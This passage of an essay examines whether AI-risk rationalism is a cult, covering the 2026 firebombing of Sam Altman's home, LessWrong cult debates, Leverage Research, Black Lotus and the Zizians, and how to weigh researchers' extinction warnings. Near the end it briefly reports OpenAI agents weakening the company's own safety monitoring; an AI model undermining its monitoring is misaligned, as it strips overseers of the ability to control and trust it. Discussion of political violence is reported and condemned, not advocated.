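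Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Torres replied that there was good reason to be upset. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects to lumping their community together with Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone, or make people immortal and surround the sun with machinery to capture its energy. Brennan calls this "an important disagreement" but admits that the two camps have a lot in common, comparing them to Lutherans, who most dislike a different kind of Lutheran.

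Resemblance to religion would count against a belief if it explained why people held that belief. If someone worries about AI because the worry replaces a lost faith, their conviction isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. Torres's own history makes this explanation plausible for some believers, but gives little reason to think it applies to veteran AI researchers such as Hinton and Bengio. A warning's form also doesn't show whether it is right. Climate scientists predict catastrophe, ask for sacrifices and say that time is short too, and they have earned trust because their forecasts of warming have mostly come true. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting what superhuman AI would do, and that is a better reason to doubt the warnings than their resemblance to religious prophecy.

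Torres also believes that trying to bring about the TESCREAL future would end in human extinction. So a person can think both that the people racing to build AI are following a religion and that what they are building could kill everyone.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. By May he faced 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. Someone also fired shots at the house within three days of the firebombing. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI.

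Moreno-Gama had called himself an "AI safetyist" in an interview and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. The Decoder (2026) reports that in December he wrote on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

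On the day of the attack on Altman, Andreessen posted a photograph of Charles Manson and wrote that people who preach an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. The comparison fails because a jury convicted Manson of murder for directing his followers to kill, whereas Yudkowsky and most other prominent doomers condemned the attack. The newsletter Dossier, which is hostile to the doomers, acknowledges this but makes a stronger argument. It says that the greater the harm, the more extreme a response a utilitarian can justify, so someone who expects extinction and sees petitions fail will eventually find violence justified.

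Yudkowsky (2026) answers in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence would not work. He argues that a ban on superhuman AI must hold everywhere, because an AI built in Iceland could kill people in California. If someone stopped one executive or one company, others would buy the same chips and carry on. He compares such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which is useless however desperate the parent is. He does want states to enforce a treaty, by airstrike on a rogue data centre if diplomacy fails. Unlike an individual's firebombing, that kind of force can be announced in advance and avoided by obeying the law.

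This defeats the argument in Dossier as long as violence is useless. Yudkowsky concedes that closing part of the industry might buy slightly more time, and a desperate person might overrate that benefit. Refusing violence on principle doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of whether it would work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz states the principle in the title of *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, which says that most prominent people worried about AI risk have condemned violence for years.

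Yudkowsky also mocks the inference that AI cannot be dangerous because someone might use the danger to justify violence. If a chemist finds poison in a reservoir and an angry resident attacks the water company's manager, the water is still poisoned. The chemist may still have a duty to announce her finding carefully. Tech Policy Press makes this milder argument about AI, saying that less apocalyptic language could help prevent attacks. The argument also applies to AI companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

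### Ten warning signs

In 2025 LessWrong users argued in two posts over whether rationalism is a cult, in much the way Yudkowsky had described. One writer, annoyed by a newspaper article, searched for the warning signs of a cult and checked rationalism against the first list of ten that came up. The writer found that one sign applied, a feeling of never being "good enough", and that the other nine did not, including authoritarian leadership, intolerance of criticism and the abuse of members.

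A commenter then applied the same ten signs to Mormonism, answering as a believer might. Mormons hold votes of confidence in their leaders, the church conducts an internal audit each year, and its teachers encourage young people to ask questions. On those answers, Mormonism showed one or two signs, about the same as rationalism. The commenter thought that most people who leave the church consider it a cult, so the result depended on who was answering. Another reader found such a thorough denial suspicious in itself, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that any answer sounds like a defence.

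The opposing post, *Yes, Rationalism is a Cult*, reaches its verdict by defining a cult differently, as an ideology that wins support by keeping people from noticing its contradictions. Its example is that LessWrong gives established users more votes, which can bury unwelcome views. Commenters objected that this definition makes every group a cult, including a supermarket that claims always to have the best deals. The author agreed and gave Mormonism a 9 out of 10, rationalism a 5 and mathematics a 0, but admitted that the numbers were more or less random.

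One of these commenters rescored rationalism on the ten signs. He gave it full marks on none but more than zero on several, "notably" on intolerance of criticism, which the first writer had flatly ruled out. They could have investigated this disagreement, for instance by following what happened to people who criticised the community's leading figures. Neither post names *Cultish Countercultishness*, nor does Graves's reply to Cegłowski, though Graves does borrow the principle that argument screens off authority from another of Yudkowsky's essays.

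### When most people are worried

Yudkowsky suspects that people call a group a cult mainly because it seems odd. If so, the charge should fade as the group's beliefs become common. By late 2026 concern about AI was too common in the United States to be eccentric. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, being somewhat concerned is much weaker than Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and people can think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their jobs.

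People inside the industry were saying similar things. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

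People still make the charge. Andreessen repeated it in April, Boing Boing recommended Cegłowski's version in June, and Maréchal published hers the month Coxon resigned. She thinks the spread of these beliefs makes matters worse, because the people she calls kooks now hold power. Andreessen had already explained away the beliefs' popularity in 2023, when he wrote that the cult had "pulled in" industry experts and wealthy donors. Wider agreement with the accused will not persuade accusers who think this way.

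But Yudkowsky's suspicion was about nervous newcomers, not opponents with a policy to defend, and no pollster seems to have asked newcomers whether they still worry about joining a cult. In some circles, the pressure to conform may now push people toward concern about AI risk instead of away from it. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. A guest who thinks AI is harmless would be the lonely dissenter there.

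## Whether the essay deflects scrutiny of real groups

Suppose a guest goes home from one of those Bay Area parties and tells her hosts that they all seem to think alike. If they have read Yudkowsky, they could reply that she is only worried about what her other friends would think of her. One objection to the essay is that it invites this reply. In steps, it runs:

1. Yudkowsky explains the question "This isn't a cult, is it?" by the asker's fear of holding an odd belief alone.
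2. Members who accept his explanation can apply it to anyone who criticises their group.
3. They can then dismiss a criticism because of its supposed motive, without finding out whether it is true.
4. Dismissing critics in this way is itself a warning sign. Yudkowsky quotes the checklist item in *Cultish Countercultishness*: "group members encouraged to distrust outside criticism as having hidden motives".

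The second step goes beyond what Yudkowsky wrote. He describes nervous newcomers seeking reassurance, which a reporter who has interviewed former members isn't looking for. He also tells readers to judge a group by how it reasons and treats its members, and says both of his own causes are at risk. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Cultish Countercultishness* keeps the instructions to investigate but omits the fear of lonely dissent.

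Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to tell a nervous newcomer from someone with a valid criticism, and the same person can be both. He complains that whatever he answers, he seems to be defending something. Explaining the question as nervousness about what friends think puts the asker in a similar position, because if she denies caring, she sounds much like someone who does care. The group's members would do better to ask her what she noticed about the group.

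They could easily be wrong about her motive, too. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. reports survey data on what leads people to rate a group as cult-like. Respondents relied most on signs of control, isolation and suppression of outside information, and less on unusual predictions or strange practices. The best single predictor was whether a group tried to limit its members' access to other viewpoints. This counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion that "cult" is mostly a label for weirdness, though not decisively. People who have already decided a group is a cult may assume it controls its members, and rating a group in a survey is different from wondering whether to join it.

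### What readers made of it

Readers who commented on the 2007 post raised doubts about it, but none quite made this objection. One asked why Yudkowsky had turned the debate into one about cults, since nobody thought he was starting another Jonestown. This reader was troubled that members of the Singularity Institute professed careful reasoning, yet wrote about the Singularity and radical life extension as if awaiting the Second Coming. Yudkowsky had not addressed this milder charge of bias, apart from his remark about a "Super Happy Agent". Another commenter suggested that people who ask about cults may mean a set of irrational beliefs that reinforce one another, such as the belief that anyone who denies the doctrine is persecuting the faithful. If so, they are worried about how the group reasons.

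Two later readers responded in opposite ways. One read that cults feed on groupthink and the desire for reassurance, and briefly thought that rational people don't do this, so their group was not a cult. He was appalled to catch himself using the essay as reassurance. The other, an atheist student, had found unusual kindness in a Christian group on campus but feared losing the ability to think clearly there. The student found the essay useful for deciding what to watch for and when to leave.

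Critics of the community's wider habits often don't mention the essay. RationalWiki, a website hostile to much of what Yudkowsky does, discusses the cult charge in its article *LessWrong* without mentioning the essay. The article says that LessWrong looks less like a cult than it did but that the like-mindedness behind the charge remains, and it credits users with changing their minds when they hear a good argument. It quotes Yudkowsky's reply to a critic who said that LessWrong members were harassing him and asked how it could stop. Yudkowsky suggested that the critic add a notice to every post on his blog, saying that he had written the post during "a dark period of my life" and now knew Yudkowsky to be honest. RationalWiki gives only one side of this quarrel, but the notice would have attributed the criticism to the critic's state of mind, which is closer to the third step of the objection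 than anything in the essay.

LessWrong users argued about the charge among themselves. In *Cult impressions of Less Wrong*, John Maxwell pointed out that Google was suggesting "less wrong cult" as a search, and asked how the site could make a better first impression. One user replied that even raising the topic was harmful. He blamed the accusation on Yudkowsky's posts about cults, which he thought careless readers had used against him. Elsewhere, a user argued that LessWrong, unlike the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, had developed tools against cultishness. Yudkowsky had warned against taking this kind of comfort from his posts, though the user also said that insiders should worry about being too cultish.

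But another user in Maxwell's thread used the same posts to criticize the community. He thought the site did too little to discourage happy death spirals about its own brand of rationality, and he was alarmed that more and more users felt obliged to sacrifice their lives to building a safe AI. As a test, he proposed that if LessWrong made few people more successful in ordinary life but won many over to its cause, it was probably teaching something other than rationality. Wei Dai, another user, wrote that a week at the Singularity Institute's house had shifted his values, although most of the effect wore off after he left.

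For a time, some LessWrong users replaced the word "cult" with "phyg", its spelling in rot13, a cipher that swaps each letter for the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. According to LessWrong's *Phyg*, people feared that discussing cults would make the site rank highly in Google searches for "cult". One user objected that using a private code word to distort the site's image was itself cultish. Another mocked the objection, saying that by this standard he had become a new L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, when he fixed the tags on his homepage.

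The practice didn't stop members from arguing about cults, as these threads show, but it was meant to make their arguments harder to find, including for a worried newcomer who searched the web for the word. It came from concern for the site's reputation, and Yudkowsky doesn't recommend it in his essay.

### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

These arguments were about appearances and habits of thought. In August 2025 Asterisk published Ozy Brennan's investigation of groups that had gone badly wrong in and around the community. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, including former partners and family friends, and spoke to people who knew the community's early years. The article's title uses the word "cults", but Brennan calls the groups "wildly dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over definitions.

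Leverage Research was an independent research organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers charted people's goals and beliefs and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then stating what one really believed. Someone who reported in a moment of irritation that they did not love their partner might end up leaving the relationship. Researchers began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people. Many came to take the occult literally, and factions eventually fought one another with rituals.

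Black Lotus was a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill that took much of its outlook from a role-playing game. According to Brennan, Dill taught that people act from hidden selfish motives, and he dissected outsiders' choices to expose those motives. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he asked several others to talk to that follower, and if three told him he was wrong, he sent the fourth. One former member thought this ideology did more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs.

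The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, are the most notorious of the three, and Brennan links them to six violent deaths. They believed in an obscure version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. *The Zizians*, a website about the group, adds that they saw arguments against strict veganism as struggles for power rather than moral arguments.

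Dill and the Zizians both explained disagreement by hidden motives, as the checklist item describes, but the motives they alleged were selfishness and power, not a fear of seeming odd. Brennan does not trace this habit to Yudkowsky's essay but does put some of the blame on the Sequences as a whole. In Brennan's view, the Sequences imply that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve all their problems and make them part of an elite that shapes the future, and some of the people this attracts want an authority who will perfect them.

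Brennan's main finding conflicts with the essay more directly. Yudkowsky mocks the idea that weird beliefs are "the direct cause of the problems" in cults. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core cause of their groups' problems, and that isolation and manipulation made them worse. The clearest case is Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly murdered the main witness in a case against several Zizians. He seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog, so the group had no opportunity to use tactics such as sleep deprivation on him.

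Beliefs explain less elsewhere in Brennan's evidence. Within Leverage, research groups with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay fairly normal, while those that held ten-hour sessions on their members' psychology did not. A former member of Black Lotus said the camp was wonderful when Dill was away. The interviewees also came from a community that prides itself on acting on ideas, so they may be inclined to explain their own lives by ideas. The Zizians have no former members to ask, and Brennan calls the account of their inner workings speculative.

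Yudkowsky could reply that oddness was still not the problem. Cryonics is odd too, but it doesn't involve escalating a fight with the police. This reply fits Brennan's advice, which singles out beliefs by their conclusions. Brennan says people should be especially wary of a long, abstract argument which concludes that hurting someone is acceptable, or that one thing matters so much that nothing else does. People who expect AI to cause human extinction can easily reach the second conclusion. Some of them lack the skills to help prevent it but are so desperate to contribute that they join any project that will have them, which is dangerous whether or not their fear is justified.

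None of this establishes that rationalists form more harmful groups than other people. One of Brennan's interviewees doubted it, suggesting that rationalists are merely dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen very strange groups, some of which apparently did no harm. We can't tell whether that is a lot without counting similar groups among, for instance, start-ups or churches with as many members over the same years. Brennan's evidence is still good evidence about what happened to the people in these groups.

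### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

In 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her experiences at Leverage. The writer Aella commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented experiences like Curzi's. Aella thought trouble typically came from a strong leader, an isolated subgroup and new norms.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought this was plainly false. Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, wrote that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) between 2017 and 2019. She had said little in public until then, largely because she was afraid. Her charge matters here because MIRI was Yudkowsky's own institute, so its staff should have been the most likely to absorb his warnings about groups.

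Others who knew these organisations disputed the comparison. One commenter, who had spoken to many people about Leverage, thought its secrecy and fear of leaks were drastically worse than anything else he had seen in the community, but he allowed that MIRI and CFAR might have controlled information more than he realised. Another guessed that CFAR, like the average workplace, had been much less hellish than Leverage's psychology teams but might have hidden much despair. In the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, one person blamed much of the trouble on a man who supposedly made people paranoid about both organisations. Someone replied that this explanation gave the man's conversation almost as much power over people's minds as Leverage had attributed to "mental objects".

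Brennan's later findings support those who thought the comparison went too far. CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. Accounts of Leverage also remain disputed. Oliver Habryka, a former intern there, thought that nearly everything in Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story of Leverage Research* was literally true, but that it emphasised the wrong things.

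Hostility from outside also did harm. A later Leverage employee wrote that people had bullied and ridiculed the organisation. Brennan found that its members had to justify their work at parties instead of making small talk, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that fear of disapproval can keep people in a group as well as stop them from joining one.

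A participant in the 2021 discussion gave perhaps the best answer to the charge that the community explains criticism away. This person wrote that group houses, jargon and homemade rituals may seem cultish without being worrying, but that rationalists should still watch for signs of a cult because real cults do harm.

### Watching yourself, and keeping people who will watch you

In the essay, Yudkowsky makes each reader responsible for not thinking cultishly, whatever group they belong to. Readers must then rely on their own judgment, which a bad group distorts. Leverage's researchers examined their own minds for hours at a time, and this self-examination was often what harmed them.

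Taylor told Brennan about another way independent thinking can fail. Some rationalists come to distrust mainstream experts, find that they can't do better alone, and look for someone who seems wiser. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said.

Brennan's remedies rely less on a person's judgment in the moment. Brennan advises people to have several friends who aren't rationalists, to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to do things whose success they can judge from outside. When everyone around them believes something, Brennan advises them to check the argument themselves or ask someone they didn't meet through the group.

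At Leverage, researchers lived together to save money, dated one another, and got meals, therapy and help with their mail from the organisation. Each arrangement looked sensible or kind, but together they meant that a researcher who quit would lose a job, a home and most of their friends at once. By contrast, Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he arrived at Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He believed just as firmly that the future depended on his getting out of bed, but he learned to program there and could tell whether his code worked.

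Brennan's advice may be hardest to follow for the people who most need it. Many members of dysfunctional groups were ill, cut off from their families or barely able to pay rent in the Bay Area. Brennan warns people with nowhere else to go to be cautious about joining a high-demand group, but they often join because they have nowhere else to go. So Brennan also asks the wider community to stay friends with people in such groups without making them defend the group, and to be honest about how few of them will get jobs in AI safety. Neither Brennan's advice nor Yudkowsky's would easily have reached Snyder, who apparently acted on what he had read.

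### Warnings that the public cannot check

Yudkowsky advises anyone interested in a group's central idea to "look at the idea, not the people". This advice suits people who can follow the argument and examine the evidence. Most people who hear an AI researcher warn of extinction can do neither, so they have to decide how far to trust the researcher, and evidence about how the researcher reasons is relevant to that decision.

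Duncan (2026), a software engineer, makes this case in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation. He argues that the public has to understand the people giving the warning before it can judge how serious the warning is. He writes that the loudest of them come from one internet subculture, about 25 years old, whose alumni staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what "AI safety" means. He describes a social scene in which friendships, funding and romances overlap, but he doesn't think its members are conspiring.

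That overlap makes the warnings weaker evidence because they are less independent. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) before three researchers warn her about it. Each is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they reached their views separately, the odds rise eightfold to 8 to 19, or about 30 per cent. If all three adopted the view of one friend, their warnings count as one, and the probability is about 10 per cent. If their circle would have produced the same warnings whatever the facts, her estimate should stay at 5 per cent rather than fall below it.

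Much of what Duncan describes has little to do with independence. The Harry Potter fan fiction that drew in recruits and the community's sexual habits make the subculture look strange, but Yudkowsky objects to judging groups by their strangeness. The Secular Solstice he describes is a harder case. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall, where the chandeliers went dark one by one and the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told them he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold's distress doesn't show whether he is right. But a ceremony like this could make it harder for someone in the room to say that AI is probably safe, so an outsider may reasonably give less weight to agreement formed there.

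Distrust of the subculture also doesn't justify discounting everyone's warnings equally. Hinton and Bengio did not come to their fears through the subculture. Duncan himself reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, which makes it hard to believe that Coxon was after money, though he could still be mistaken.

How well someone has reasoned about a subject before is a better guide to how far to trust them on it than their social life is. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early and mid-2000s nobody should have been very confident that AI would leap suddenly to superhuman ability. The arguments for this had large gaps, partly because their proponents had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. If that is right, it is a reason to defer less to Yudkowsky's near-certainty, although someone who was overconfident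 twenty years ago may have better arguments now.

Some testimony requires much less trust. OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that its agents had weakened its own safety monitoring embarrassed the company, so a listener can believe it without thinking well of AI researchers. But no outsider can check Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction against a record of similar cases, so a listener who can't follow his argument has to ask how he arrived at the number and whether the people around him would have told him if they thought it was wrong.
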